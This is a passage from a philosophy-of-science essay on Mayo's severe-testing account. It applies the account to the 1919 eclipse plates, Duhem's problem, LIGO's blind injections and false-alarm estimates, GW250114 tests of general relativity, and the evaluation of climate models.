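In the 1920 paper, Dyson and colleagues explain why they suspected the astrographic telescope. It was in focus two nights before the eclipse. At 3 a.m. on 30 May, after developing four of the plates, the observers recorded a serious change of focus and wrote, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." By July the telescope was in focus again, although nobody had adjusted it. They attributed the change to the Sun's heat, which had made the mirror that fed light into the telescope expand unevenly.

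The blur mattered because of its possible effect on the scale. From the equations in the 1920 paper, one can work out that the deflection these plates give is approximately

$$\lambda \approx 1.7-0.23\,s$$

where s is the change of scale between the eclipse and July, in parts per 10,000. The plates themselves seemed to show a change of about 3.4, which leads to the published figure of 0.93. Known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion should have produced only about 0.8, and with that value the deflection is 1.52. The choice between Newton and Einstein therefore came down to whether an extra change of one part in 4,000 was real or an illusion created by measuring blurred images. Dyson and colleagues admitted that they found it difficult to say.

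In 1980, John Earman and Clark Glymour suggested that Eddington's bias in favour of Einstein may have influenced the decision. Eddington already believed the theory, and as a pacifist he hoped that a British confirmation of a German scientist's work would help to reconcile the two countries' scientists after the war. Kennefick's *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) traces the story from Earman and Glymour's carefully qualified paper through popular books to online reviewers who accused Eddington of faking his results.

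Kennefick's main defence is that Eddington did not make the decision to exclude the astrographic result. The plates belonged to the Greenwich expedition, and staff at Greenwich measured them from 2 September under Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) agrees that the two expeditions analysed their plates separately and that Dyson's team made the decision. According to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), Dyson did not share Eddington's leaning towards Einstein, and his worksheets show that the agreement with Newton required a large change of magnification as well as the loss of focus.

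That answers the accusation against Eddington well, but an impartial person can still exclude data badly. Severity depends on whether the team would have discounted these plates whatever deflection they gave. The note of 30 May is the best evidence that it would have, because the observers wrote it months before anyone measured the plates. They named a fault that could have shifted the result by the amount in dispute. They also published the figure they distrusted, along with the measurements behind it, so readers could disagree.

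Eddington applied a similar standard to his own plates. He set one aside because it lacked a star he needed, even though its deflection of 2.90 arcseconds was further from Newton's value than any other result.

Nobody can know whether Dyson would have been as strict if the blurred plates had given 1.75 arcseconds. He made the final decision on how much weight to give them after he had seen the result, and a written rule made beforehand would have been better. But if they had given 1.75 and he had counted them as a third success for Einstein, that would have been the mistake, since the 4-inch plates were enough to reject the Newtonian value without them.

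In 1979, the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine and a computer. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 arcseconds, with an error of 0.11. The astrographic plates gave 1.55, with an error of 0.34. This is close to the 1.52 that Dyson's team had calculated by assuming that the extra change of scale was not real. The large error also supports their judgement that these plates could not contribute much.

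### Could something else have bent the light?

A deflection of the right size is not yet evidence that gravity caused it. As with the failed pump at the water plant, attributing a statistical result to a particular cause requires further tests. Several scientists proposed ways to explain the deflection without giving up Newton's theory of gravity, and Mayo describes what happened to their proposals.

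One proposal was that gas in the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, had refracted the starlight. Dyson and colleagues calculated that, one solar radius above the surface, the gas would have to refract light as strongly as air at a little under a hundredth of normal atmospheric pressure, which they considered out of the question. Comets were also evidence against the proposal, since they pass close to the Sun and would not survive a journey through gas that dense.

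The physicist Oliver Lodge had announced before the results came out that he would look for a Newtonian explanation if the deflection matched Einstein's prediction. He was attached to the ether, the medium that physicists had once thought carried light, partly because he believed it let him communicate with his dead son. He suggested that gravity changes the ether's electrical properties near a massive body. The physicist Frederick Lindemann replied that this sounded promising but required choosing a different constant for each case.

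Mayo does not object to Lodge's motives or to his deciding in advance to save Newton. Trying one explanation after another is harmful when a false one has a good chance of passing, as when the company searched 20 groups of patients for a benefit. The proposals for saving Newton faced much harder tests, because each had to produce a large enough deflection without contradicting what astronomers already knew about comets, planets or light. None could do both.

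The same tests could also have counted against Einstein's explanation. It attributes the whole deflection of 1.75 arcseconds to gravity, so, as Harold Jeffreys pointed out in 1919, it would have been hard to defend if another cause had accounted for a considerable part of the deflection.

### Duhem's problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment can test a hypothesis by itself. To predict an observation O from a hypothesis H, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ about instruments, conditions and so on. If the prediction fails, then

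$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n)\rightarrow O,\quad \lnot O \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lnot(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n)$$

This shows that at least one of the statements in the bracket is false, but not which one. A prediction failed in this way when the blurred plates gave 0.93, and someone could blame general relativity, the mirror or the correction for scale without violating logic. In *The Golem*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch use the eclipse to argue that no experiment can settle a dispute between theories beyond all doubt.

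Bayesians can divide the blame between the theory and the telescope, as a simplified version of the case illustrates. Suppose someone thinks Einstein's and Newton's values are equally probable and the telescope is 90% likely to be sound. If it is sound, its standard error is 0.12. If it is faulty, every figure between 0 and 2 is equally likely. After a result of 0.93, this person gives Einstein's value a probability of about 2%. Someone who starts out 99% sure of Einstein's value will still give it 65%, and will conclude that the telescope was probably faulty.

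Mayo objects in her 1996 book that this kind of solution describes how people with certain beliefs would assign blame but does not show that the blame is deserved. The second person in the example has concluded that the telescope is faulty without examining it.

Her own answer is to test the contents of the bracket separately, each at the level where it belongs. The data model covers whether the mirror distorted the images, and the focus on other nights is evidence about this whichever theory of gravity is true. The check plates test whether the telescope produced a false displacement at Principe. The experimental model covers whether the corona bent the light. These tests also need assumptions, but usually different ones, and most of them don't involve relativity.

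This doesn't refute Duhem's logical point, and it works only if someone can test each important assumption separately, as was possible in the eclipse case. Bayesians can also use the results of these tests. If the record of the focus raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 90%, the person who started with even odds gives Einstein's value a probability of 38% after seeing the blurred plates, instead of 2%. The plates are then weak evidence, as Dyson's team said.

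Paul Meehl was suspicious of this reasoning. He thought a researcher who welcomes a successful prediction, but doesn't abandon the theory when the prediction fails, was playing "heads I win, tails you lose". Mayo replies that it depends on how capable the test was of finding the predicted effect. If every plate in 1919 had been badly blurred, anyone who took a failure to find the deflection as evidence that there was none would have committed the fallacy of acceptance.

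### Doubts about the hierarchy

Suppes's rule that data models do not depend on the theory under test is too strict for what Eddington did at Principe, where part of that theory went into the data model. To find out how two plates were rotated against each other, he needed star positions that gravity would also have shifted slightly. He corrected for this by subtracting three quarters of Einstein's predicted shift, which is midway between the two theories' predictions, to treat them fairly.

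The initial result was 1.65 arcseconds. Subtracting Einstein's full shift would have lowered it by about 0.06, and subtracting Newton's would have raised it by the same amount, to 1.71. Eddington corrected for this and reported 1.61. The plates count against the Newtonian value even when the calculation assumes it, so the assumption cannot explain the result. A better rule than Suppes's would allow a data model to use the theory, provided that someone shows the conclusion would hold under a different assumption.

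Theory can influence data in ways that are harder to measure. Kennefick cites Earman and Glymour's observation that St John reversed his verdict on the solar redshift after the eclipse results won wide acceptance. If the eclipse results changed how he read his own spectra, the redshift was a less severe test of relativity than it seemed.

The philosopher Koray Karaca argued in 2018 that the hierarchy also leaves out a stage of large modern experiments, the acquisition of data. His example is ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Protons cross paths there tens of millions of times a second, far more often than ATLAS can record. An automatic system called a trigger decides within moments which collisions to keep, and the rest are lost. Physicists choose the trigger's criteria partly based on what the theories under test predict. Karaca concludes that theory shapes the data before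 there is any data model, and that the hierarchy needs an additional model of data acquisition.

He is right that this stage deserves separate scrutiny, because no later analysis can recover a collision that the trigger rejected. Mayo could fit it under experimental design, but Dyson's problem was simpler than the one at ATLAS because he could discount the blurred plates and still keep them for someone to remeasure 60 years later. Physicists have to check a trigger by other means, such as recording a small random sample of collisions whether or not they meet its criteria, or running simulated collisions through it to see what it would miss.

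Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker argued in 2021 that people should judge data, and models of data, by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose, and that data adequate for one purpose may be inadequate for another. The blurred plates fit this view well. Dyson and colleagues said the plates supported the 4-inch results in one respect, since they showed a considerable outward deflection. The plates were good enough to count against the view that gravity doesn't affect light, but not to choose between 0.87 and 1.75.

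Bokulich and Parker also point out that scientists often reuse data for new purposes, so the history of a data set affects what others can infer from it. The Sobral plates were visibly blurred, but only the observers' notes showed that the telescope had been in focus two nights earlier and that it returned to focus by July without anyone touching it.

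## Gravitational-wave detection: planted signals and tests of one part of a theory at a time

Dyson's team could only argue about whether they would have distrusted the blurred plates regardless of the deflection measured from them. Physicists who search for gravitational waves can measure how often their methods go wrong, because they can plant signals in their own data and construct data without signals.

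General relativity predicts that two stars or black holes spiralling into each other send out ripples in spacetime, which stretch and squeeze distances as they pass. The LIGO detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, use lasers to measure these changes in perpendicular arms four kilometres long. Virgo, near Pisa in Italy, works the same way. The expected changes in length are about a ten-thousandth of the diameter of a proton, and the detectors also pick up many short bursts of noise, known as glitches.

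### A fake signal in a sealed envelope

On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded a signal that swept upwards in frequency, as a merger should. Staff alerted astronomers, who used telescopes to search part of the sky for an afterglow. The staff knew that the signal might be fake, because the analysts had agreed beforehand that a few colleagues could secretly add some signals to the data, or none, and keep the details in a sealed envelope.

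According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, the teams spent the next six months treating the signal as real. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked it, and the vote that the evidence was good enough was unanimous. On 14 March 2011, the teams opened the envelope and learned that their colleagues had produced the signal by moving the detectors' mirrors.

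LIGO (2017) later described secretly planting signals as a guard against confirmation bias. Researchers had to remember that a signal could be real or planted, whether they were hoping for a Nobel Prize or expecting a fake. The exercise tested the whole detection process, from the mirrors to the final vote, including people's willingness to believe a real signal.

Finding one planted signal is only weak evidence of how often the teams would find others. If they find a fraction r of such signals, they miss any given one with probability 1 − r. At r = 0.5 that probability is 0.5, so the claim that they find more than half passes with a severity of only 0.5.

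*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports an earlier exercise in which the data-quality rules excluded a planted merger because it happened to fall in a period of strong ground motion at Livingston. The team wrote afterwards that it would probably have pursued the signal anyway and ruled out the ground motion as its cause. Because the team said this after the envelope was opened, it is weaker evidence than a decision made beforehand would have been.

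### Counting false alarms

To find mergers, analysts compare the data with a large set of predicted waveforms, called templates. They keep a candidate only if similar templates match in at least two detectors at nearly the same time. Glitches can coincide by accident, so analysts need to know how often noise alone would produce such a match. They can't measure this directly because they can't shield the detectors from gravitational waves.

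Instead, they shift one detector's record relative to the other's. A gravitational wave takes at most about a hundredth of a second to travel between the LIGO sites, so if the shift is longer than that, a wave can no longer match itself in the two records. The analysts search the shifted data as before, count the accidental coincidences, and repeat this with many different shifts. With T seconds of data and shifts in steps of s seconds, they can make about T/s shifts, each providing T seconds of artificial data:

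$$T_{\text{background}}\approx\frac{T}{s}\times T=\frac{T^2}{s}$$

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) estimates how often noise alone would produce a signal as loud as the planted one. The team first shifted the detectors' data in time relative to each other 100 times. None of these shifts produced anything as loud in the signal's mass range, which showed only that noise would do so less than once in 23 years. The team then shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of five seconds, giving the equivalent of 200,000 years of data. Five coincidences were at least as loud as the signal, a rate of one in 40,000 years. But the search had covered three mass ranges and two combinations of detectors, which made six chances for a false alarm, so the corrected rate was about one in 7,000 years. For the 0.47 years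 of data analysed, the probability of such a false alarm was about 0.00007.

All five coincidences paired the planted signal's appearance at Hanford with a glitch at Livingston. When the team left out eight seconds around the event, the coincidences disappeared. A severe test requires working out what would happen if the candidate were only noise. In that case the loud event at Hanford would be noise too, so keeping the coincidences in the background estimate was the right choice.

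The first real detection, GW150914, arrived on 14 September 2015. According to a LIGO technical note, many, if not all, of the scientists who knew about it assumed it was another planted signal. Analysts shifted one detector's data relative to the other's in steps of a tenth of a second, which turned sixteen days of data into 608,000 years of background containing nothing as loud. After a correction for three classes of signal, *GW150914* (2016) gives a false-alarm rate below one in 203,000 years and a probability below 2 in 10 million that noise would produce such an event during the search. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) lowers the limit on the false-alarm rate to one in about 1.7 million years. The limit fell because the analysts had about three times as much data, and the background grows with the square of the observing time.

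These figures cover only accidental coincidences. A disturbance such as a distant electromagnetic storm could reach both sites together, but shifting the records would separate its effects too, so the method cannot measure how often this happens. To detect such disturbances, the teams rely on seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and radio receivers. They have produced disturbances on purpose to check that these instruments are much more sensitive to them than the detectors are.

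The claim that the planted signal was not an accidental coincidence passed a severe test, and it was true. But no number of time shifts could have revealed that the signal came from colleagues moving the detectors' mirrors rather than from merging stars.

### Counting missed signals

Abadie and colleagues measured how often their search misses a signal by adding many simulated signals to the recorded data and counting how many the search found at each distance. If it found 900 of 1,000, the claim that it finds more than 88% of such signals would pass with a severity of about 0.97.

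The failure to find any real signals in 2009 and 2010 would have meant little without this measurement, which let the team set an upper limit on how often mergers happen. For pairs of neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars, the limit was 1.3 mergers per 10,000 cubic megaparsecs per year (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years). This was over 100 times the rate that astronomers considered realistic, so finding no signals was not evidence against their estimate.

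| Procedure | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time shifts | False alarms from accidental coincidences | Disturbances that reach both sites together |
| Simulated signals added to the data | Missed signals | Signals unlike the simulations, and human mistakes |
| Blind injection | Whether the whole organisation accepts a genuine-looking signal | Rare failures, because there are few such tests |

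### Letting one coefficient vary

GW150914 was excellent evidence that gravitational waves exist, but many theories of gravity predict such waves. To test general relativity more closely, physicists study the shape of the signal. While two black holes are still circling each other, the wave's phase, which is its position in the cycle of peaks and troughs, depends on their orbital speed v through a series of the form

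$$\Phi(v)\propto v^{-5}\left(\varphi_0+\varphi_2v^2+\varphi_3v^3+\dots\right)$$

where v is a fraction of the speed of light. Relativity fixes each coefficient φ once the masses and spins are known. Analysts replace one coefficient φᵢ by φᵢ(1 + δᵢ) and estimate δᵢ together with the masses and spins. If relativity is right, δᵢ is zero.

After the black holes merge, the new one rings like a bell. The frequencies and decay times of the ringing depend only on the new black hole's mass and spin, so analysts can also let those frequencies and decay times vary from their predicted values.

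The best single event for these tests is GW250114, from January 2025. Its signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far it stands out from the noise, is 76, about three times that of GW150914. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025) gives these 90% ranges for departures from the predicted values:

| Quantity | GW250114 alone | Earlier events combined |
|---|---|---|
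| Leading coefficient, φ₀ | −3% to 3% | −9% to 9% |
| Coefficient φ₃ | −3% to 2% | −7% to 7% |
| Main ringing frequency | 0% to 4% | −6% to 6% |
| Time for the main ringing to fade | −10% to 9% | 0% to 34% |

GW150914 came from a similar pair of black holes. The range of values a signal allows for φ₀ narrows roughly in proportion to the signal's loudness, so GW150914 could bound φ₀ only to within about 10%.

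The ranges are Bayesian, but with a flat prior we can read them approximately as severities. The claim that φ₀ is at most 3% above its predicted value passes with a severity of about 0.95, and the claim that it is at most 1% above passes with a severity of about 0.7.

In the earlier events, the ringing seemed to last slightly longer than relativity predicts. When frequency and fading time are considered together, relativity's prediction lies on the edge of the region that holds 85% of the posterior probability. The teams suggest several explanations, including irregular noise, unrealistic priors and the small number of events. Meehl would have asked whether they would look as hard for faults in a result that agreed with relativity. But a discrepancy of this size isn't very surprising by chance, and it did not recur in GW250114, whose estimated range for the fading time excludes the 16% excess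 at the centre of the earlier estimate.

The table covers cases where one quantity departs from relativity, or two for the ringing. But a different theory of gravity might change several coefficients at once. When the analysts let six coefficients vary together, the effects of one can hide those of another, so they look for the combinations that the data constrain best. They bound the best-constrained combination to within about 2% and the next to within about 13%. Depending on the method, only two or three of the six combinations have informative bounds.

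The paper also shows why auditing is needed. Shortly before publication, the teams discovered a software error that made some results look too precise. They corrected the ranges for GW250114 in the table but had not yet corrected the bounds on combinations, where they expected the effect to be small.

They used planted signals again to check their bound on a fainter ringing frequency, which they had placed between 41% below and 19% above the predicted value. Their model always includes this frequency, so the bound might have come from the model instead of the data. They analysed a simulated signal without that part of the wave, and the bound became uninformative. This is good evidence that the original bound came from the data.

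Another of their comparisons is less convincing. To show that the ringing resembled a simulation based on relativity, they combined the simulation with ten different samples of noise and presented the combination that looked most like GW250114, which biases the comparison toward a match.

### What remains after the best fit

Analysts can also look for departures from general relativity without specifying which coefficient has changed. They subtract the best-fitting waveform from the data and test whether the detectors still share a signal. *Tests of general relativity with GW150914* (2016) reported that any remaining shared signal had a signal-to-noise ratio of at most 7.3, with 95% probability. For GW250114, the 90% limit was 6.86. About 34% of nearby stretches of pure noise gave a limit at least as high (p = 0.34).

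To treat this p-value as evidence that relativity is exactly right would be the fallacy of acceptance. A measure called the fitting factor shows how large a departure could remain hidden:

$$\text{FF}=\frac{\rho_{\text{signal}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{signal}}^2+\rho_{\text{residual}}^2}}$$

Here ρ is a signal-to-noise ratio, and a perfect fit gives a value of 1. The lower limit on this value was 0.96 for GW150914 and 0.996 for GW250114. The second limit is higher because GW250114 was much louder, while the limits on the residuals, which depend mostly on noise, are almost the same. A residual of 6.86 would still be 9% as strong as the GW250114 signal. The residual test can detect many more kinds of departure than the tests of single coefficients, but only if they are fairly large.

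### Departures that the fit absorbs

The templates come from general relativity, so they may hide the theory's mistakes. The physicists Nicolás Yunes and Frans Pretorius described this bias in 2009 and proposed waveforms with adjustable departures from relativity. The philosopher Lydia Patton uses their work to argue that loosening a theory's formal structure can make the theory easier to test. The philosopher Jamee Elder emphasises that nobody has independent access to the merging black holes, so physicists must use the theory under test to work out what produced the signal.

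An error in the chirp mass can hide a departure from relativity in the leading coefficient. That coefficient's contribution to the phase depends on the *chirp mass*, a combination of the two masses, raised to the power −5/3. Suppose the true coefficient is 5% larger than relativity predicts. A template with a chirp mass about 3% too small will reproduce that contribution exactly, so subtracting the template leaves no trace of the error in this term. Only the later terms and the merger can reveal it.

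Something similar happened by accident in 2010. The colleagues who planted the signal had used old software with an outdated waveform model. The search still found the signal, but the analysts concluded that it came from two black holes, although the simulated pair was a black hole and a neutron star. They discovered the mismatch only after opening the envelope. A reversed sign in one detector had also led them to the wrong part of the sky. So a search can detect a signal even when the waveform is wrong, but analysts may then misidentify the source.

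Physicists can check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of a gravitational-wave signal agree by estimating the final black hole's mass separately from each. For the signal GW250114, the difference between the two estimates is between −4% and 9%. This range is consistent with no difference, but it is wide enough that a 3% error in one estimate could easily go unnoticed.

Another safeguard is to search for bursts without using templates, but this makes the search less sensitive. According to slides by Hayama (2011), one such search estimated that noise would produce something like the planted signal once in 3.3 years. To count as a detection, a signal had to be rarer than once in eight years, so the search missed a signal that the template search rated at one in 7,000. GW150914 was loud enough that a search without templates found it first.

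The worry is therefore justified for small departures from relativity, but physicists can measure how serious it is by planting signals with departures of known size and checking how large a departure must be for the analysis to detect it.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

None of these results shows that general relativity as a whole is true. The philosophers Alan Chalmers, Larry Laudan and Alan Musgrave have raised this as an objection to severe testing, and it is a central topic of *Error and Inference* (2010), which Robert reviewed. General relativity could be false in countless ways, including ways nobody has imagined, and in some of those cases the results so far would be the same. The tests could not have detected those errors, so it seems to follow that no large theory can ever pass a severe test.

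Mayo accepts the conclusion but does not consider it a defect, because smaller claims can still pass severe tests, such as the claim that φ₀ departs from its prediction by at most 3%. The denial of this claim covers every larger departure, whichever theory predicts it. Researchers can establish the claim without accepting the rest of relativity, and it constrains even theories that nobody has proposed yet. For example, the GW250114 teams used their bound on the ringing frequency to set an approximate limit on dynamical Chern–Simons gravity, a rival theory.

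She also thinks that accepting the whole theory would discourage physicists from looking for its mistakes. If they ask which parts have passed, they can see where to look next.

This reply works best when an experiment measures a quantity directly. The bound on φ₀ depends more on theory, because the analysis holds the other coefficients at the values relativity predicts. An unknown theory that changed all of them might go undetected. Allowing more coefficients to vary reduces this risk but weakens the bounds. Mayo can say that the claim has passed within a certain family of waveforms, and the test of the residual can detect some departures outside that family.

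Chalmers and Musgrave can still object that this leaves too little to rely on. People use theories to predict things they haven't tested, and Mayo's account is weakest here because a list of passed tests doesn't show how far beyond those tests a theory can be trusted. Unknown rivals matter little when predicting the early part of another merger between black holes of similar mass, because any acceptable rival must give nearly the same result there. They matter much more when using relativity to describe the centre of a black hole, which no test has probed. Accepting the whole theory as the best available would allow the second prediction, but the prediction would be no better tested. A user needs a separate argument that the new case resembles the tested ones in relevant ways.

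### The Bayesian catch-all

Bayesians meet the same difficulty when they calculate a posterior probability. Besides relativity, H, and the known rivals, R, they need a **catch-all hypothesis**, C, that the truth is something nobody has thought of:

$$P(H\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid H)P(H)}{P(x\mid H)P(H)+P(x\mid R)P(R)+P(x\mid C)P(C)}$$

P(x | C) is difficult to assign because nobody can say what an unspecified theory predicts. Suppose someone starts with probabilities of 0.6 for relativity, 0.3 for the known rivals and 0.1 for the catch-all, and the data are 100 times more probable under relativity than under the known rivals. Relativity's posterior probability is then 0.995 if the data are impossible under the catch-all, but 0.85 if they are as probable under the catch-all as under relativity. Even data that ruled out the known rivals would raise the 0.85 only to 0.86.

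Wesley Salmon proposed leaving out the catch-all and comparing only theories that have been proposed. The ratio of two theories' posterior probabilities doesn't depend on P(x | C), the probability of the data given the catch-all, so they can be compared without it. But a theory can be much more probable than its known rivals and still be false.

Robert thinks Mayo gives the catch-all too much importance, and he points out that her own requirement also needs a probability for the data if the hypothesis is false. He adds that researchers who reject a model need a definite alternative to continue their work, and that it is pointless to worry about every possible rival because some model will always fit any given data set perfectly. Researchers using Bayes factors can also add a new theory when someone proposes it, without recalculating the support for the old ones.

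Severity offers no way to calculate what unknown theories predict, and a Bayesian testing general relativity as a whole lacks the same information. A Bayesian who wants a posterior has to choose a value for P(x | C), or show how the answer changes over a range of values. A severe tester reports that the theory as a whole has not passed a severe test, and turns to smaller claims whose denials can be spelled out. Bayesians can do that too, as the GW250114 teams did when they calculated posterior ranges for one coefficient at a time.

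## Climate models: which claims can be severely tested

Climate scientists test the effect of a known dose of carbon dioxide on simulated Earths because they have no second real one. Physicists, by contrast, can add a known signal to a real gravitational-wave detector. A general circulation model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, water and heat move between the cells. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers add simplified formulas, called parameterisations, for their average effect on each cell. Newer neural weather models instead learn from past data.

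People rely on climate models for claims as different as what caused recent warming and how much rain one region will get in 2080. A severe test of the claim about warming may barely test the claim about rainfall.

### Looking for each kind of error

In 2008, the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that Mayo's account could improve how scientists evaluate simulations. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) expressed the severity requirement in terms of detecting errors. For a simulation, this means asking how the result could be wrong and whether the checks so far would have revealed each possible mistake.

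A comparison with observations cannot do this alone, because the mismatch it measures is a sum:

$$E_{\text{total}}=E_{\text{numerical}}+E_{\text{code}}+E_{\text{physics}}+E_{\text{observation}}$$

If a programming mistake makes a simulated ocean 0.3 degrees too warm and a poor cloud formula makes it 0.3 degrees too cold, the two errors cancel. The table therefore lists a separate check for each kind of error and splits physics errors into three kinds.

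| Kind of error | Climate example | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong physics | An ozone model without the chemical reactions on airborne particles | Compare it with a model that includes them |
| Poorly known parameter | The rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain | Vary it across its plausible range |
| Wrong inputs | An inaccurate record of past emissions | Rerun the model with another record |
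| Numerical approximation | Grid cells so wide that they flatten a mountain range | Use smaller cells |
| Programming mistake | A flow of heat with the wrong sign | Run the code on a problem with a known answer |
| Faulty observations | A change in how ships measure sea temperature | Compare different instruments |

Numerical errors are the easiest to measure. For example, a model might give average rainfall of 3.0 millimetres a day with cells 200 kilometres wide and 2.6 with cells 100 kilometres wide. If the method's error should fall to a quarter whenever the width halves, the drop of 0.4 is three quarters of the original error. The finer run still has an error of about 0.13, and cells 50 kilometres wide should give 2.5. Any other figure would suggest a problem. Climate models rarely allow such a clean check, because a cloud formula that works in large cells may not work in small ones,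 so refining the grid changes how well the model represents the physics as well as the numerical error.

Programmers can test code more strictly. They choose a temperature pattern, calculate the heating that would produce it, and check whether the code returns the pattern when given that heating. This test doesn't show whether they are solving the right equations.

According to RealClimate (2013), a blog run by climate scientists, many models produce two bands of tropical rain where the real Earth has mostly one. The models are plainly biased, but scientists have struggled to find the cause because the rain depends on so many parts of a simulation.

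### Why matching the past can be a weak test

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said it had confidence in climate models because they are based on physics and reproduce present and past climate well. The philosopher Joel Katzav objected in 2011 that a model's accuracy does not show how severely it has been tested. If modellers adjust a model to fit certain data, it will probably fit them even if its predictions are poor.

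Curry's blog post *Should we assess climate model predictions in light of severe tests?* reprints much of Katzav's argument. Katzav used Popper's criterion, on which a test is severe only if background knowledge makes failure likely, and applied it by looking at what the previous generation of models got wrong. Those models reproduced the warming of the late twentieth century fairly well, so another success there would not be surprising. They did badly on the warming of the late 1930s and early 1940s, so that period would be a more severe test for their successors. He concluded that severe tests played only a limited part in assessing climate predictions and should play a larger one.

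Data that meet this criterion are hard for models to match, but they may not test the claim that matters. If the warming around 1940 was partly a chance fluctuation in the oceans, even a perfect model would usually miss it, because every run has its own fluctuations. A model that responds wrongly to carbon dioxide might match the warming by luck. Mayo's requirement is more useful here because it concerns how often a model would fit the record despite being wrong about the claim being tested.

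Modellers can make a fit more likely without cheating. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O’Loughlin describes how they tune parameters to improve agreement with observations, and says that knowledge of the tuning mostly stays with the institution that did it. He also cites Parker's point that modellers who already know the record may choose between two reasonable formulas with that record in mind, so the data can influence the model even if nobody adjusts a parameter.

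Errors that cancel are a more serious problem for predictions. The next table compares two invented models, with heating and cooling effects in watts per square metre. Aerosols are airborne particles, such as those from burning coal, and most of them cool the climate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heating by greenhouse gases so far | 3 | 3 |
| Cooling by aerosols so far | 1 | 1.75 |
| Warming per watt per square metre | 0.5°C | 0.8°C |
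| Warming so far | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Later warming, with heating of 6 and cooling of 0.5 | 2.75°C | 4.4°C |

Both match the past exactly, and at least one is badly wrong about the future. Jeffrey Kiehl found something similar in 2007 among the models then in use. Those that responded more strongly to heating tended to include less heating.

Agreement among many models is also weaker evidence than it looks if the models share parts. Suppose a claim is false, but each of five models would still support it with probability 0.3. If their mistakes are independent, all five will support it only 0.2% of the time, so their agreement gives the claim a severity of 0.998. If the mistake comes from a formula they all use, they will all be wrong together 30% of the time, and the severity is 0.7. Real collections of models fall between these two cases. Modelling groups do not coordinate how their models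 differ, and O’Loughlin mentions a comparison in which four models had started from the same code.

The historical record leaves room for wide disagreement among climate models. The models that the IPCC assessed in 2021 predicted between 1.8 and 5.6°C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC combined several other kinds of evidence and judged 2.5 to 4°C to be the likely range, so it did not treat every model as equally credible.

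Predictions published before the warming happened are harder to dismiss. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections dating from 1970 to 2007. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were after the team adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual heating effects of gases and other influences. That adjustment is fair for testing how temperature responds to a given amount of heating, although it lets a projection pass after failing at first. If greenhouse gases had little effect on climate, most of these projections would probably have failed. The comparison is much less useful for distinguishing an eventual warming of 2.5°C from one of 4°C, because the oceans delay part of the response.

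### Fingerprints of warming

A rise in average temperature does not by itself show what caused it. RealClimate (2010) warns against fitting a smooth curve to the temperature record, then attributing the curve to causes outside the climate system and the remaining wiggles to natural variation. It recommends comparing patterns across the surface, up through the atmosphere and in the oceans.

Height is especially useful for telling greenhouse gases from the Sun. A brighter Sun would warm the atmosphere from top to bottom. Extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, because it lets the thin air there radiate more heat away. A fingerprint study uses such differences as follows:

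1. Scientists simulate the response to each cause separately. This gives a pattern $x_G$ for greenhouse gases, $x_S$ for the Sun and so on.
2. They run the model for centuries with these causes held constant, to find how much the climate varies by itself.
3. They look for the multipliers β that best fit the observed pattern y, giving most weight to places where natural variation is small:

$$y=\beta_G x_G+\beta_S x_S+\dots+u$$

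4. They check that the multiplier for greenhouse gases is clearly above 0 and consistent with 1, and that the remainder u is no larger than natural variation could explain.

Invented figures for just two heights make the logic visible. Over 40 years, a model predicts that greenhouse gases will warm the lower atmosphere by 0.8 degrees and cool the stratosphere by 2.0. A brightening of the Sun that produced the same warming below would also warm the stratosphere by 0.8. Instruments record 0.8 degrees of warming below and 1.72 degrees of cooling above, so

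$$0.8\beta_G+0.8\beta_S=0.8\qquad -2.0\beta_G+0.8\beta_S=-1.72$$

The solution is 0.9 for greenhouse gases and 0.1 for the Sun. The first equation would also hold if the Sun had caused all of the warming. The second rules that out, because the Sun would have warmed the stratosphere.

Calculating a severity requires an estimate of how much 40-year changes vary naturally. If the model's standard deviations for this variation are 0.15 degrees in the lower atmosphere and 0.3 in the stratosphere, and the two vary independently, the standard error of β_G is 0.12. The claim that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming in the lower atmosphere (β_G > 0.5) then passes with a severity above 0.999. The severity falls to 0.95 if natural variation is twice as large as in the model, and to 0.87 if it is three times as large.

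The assumption about natural variation is hard to check because thermometer records cover less than two centuries and include human influence. Katzav and Parker's *Issues in the Theoretical Foundations of Climate Science* lists the theory of internal variability (variation that arises within the climate system) among the field's outstanding issues. The equation also assumes that this variation simply adds to the effect of outside causes, but the two might interact.

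Shepherd (2021), in *Bringing physical reasoning into statistical practice in climate-change science*, objects to the dominance of methods based on repeated sampling, because there is only one Earth to sample. The severities above describe imaginary repetitions of the same 40 years, which have to be simulated, so a single figure could be wrong if the simulations misjudge natural variation. It is more informative to report how much the model would have to underestimate that variation before the conclusion failed, as the figures for doubled and tripled variation begin to do.

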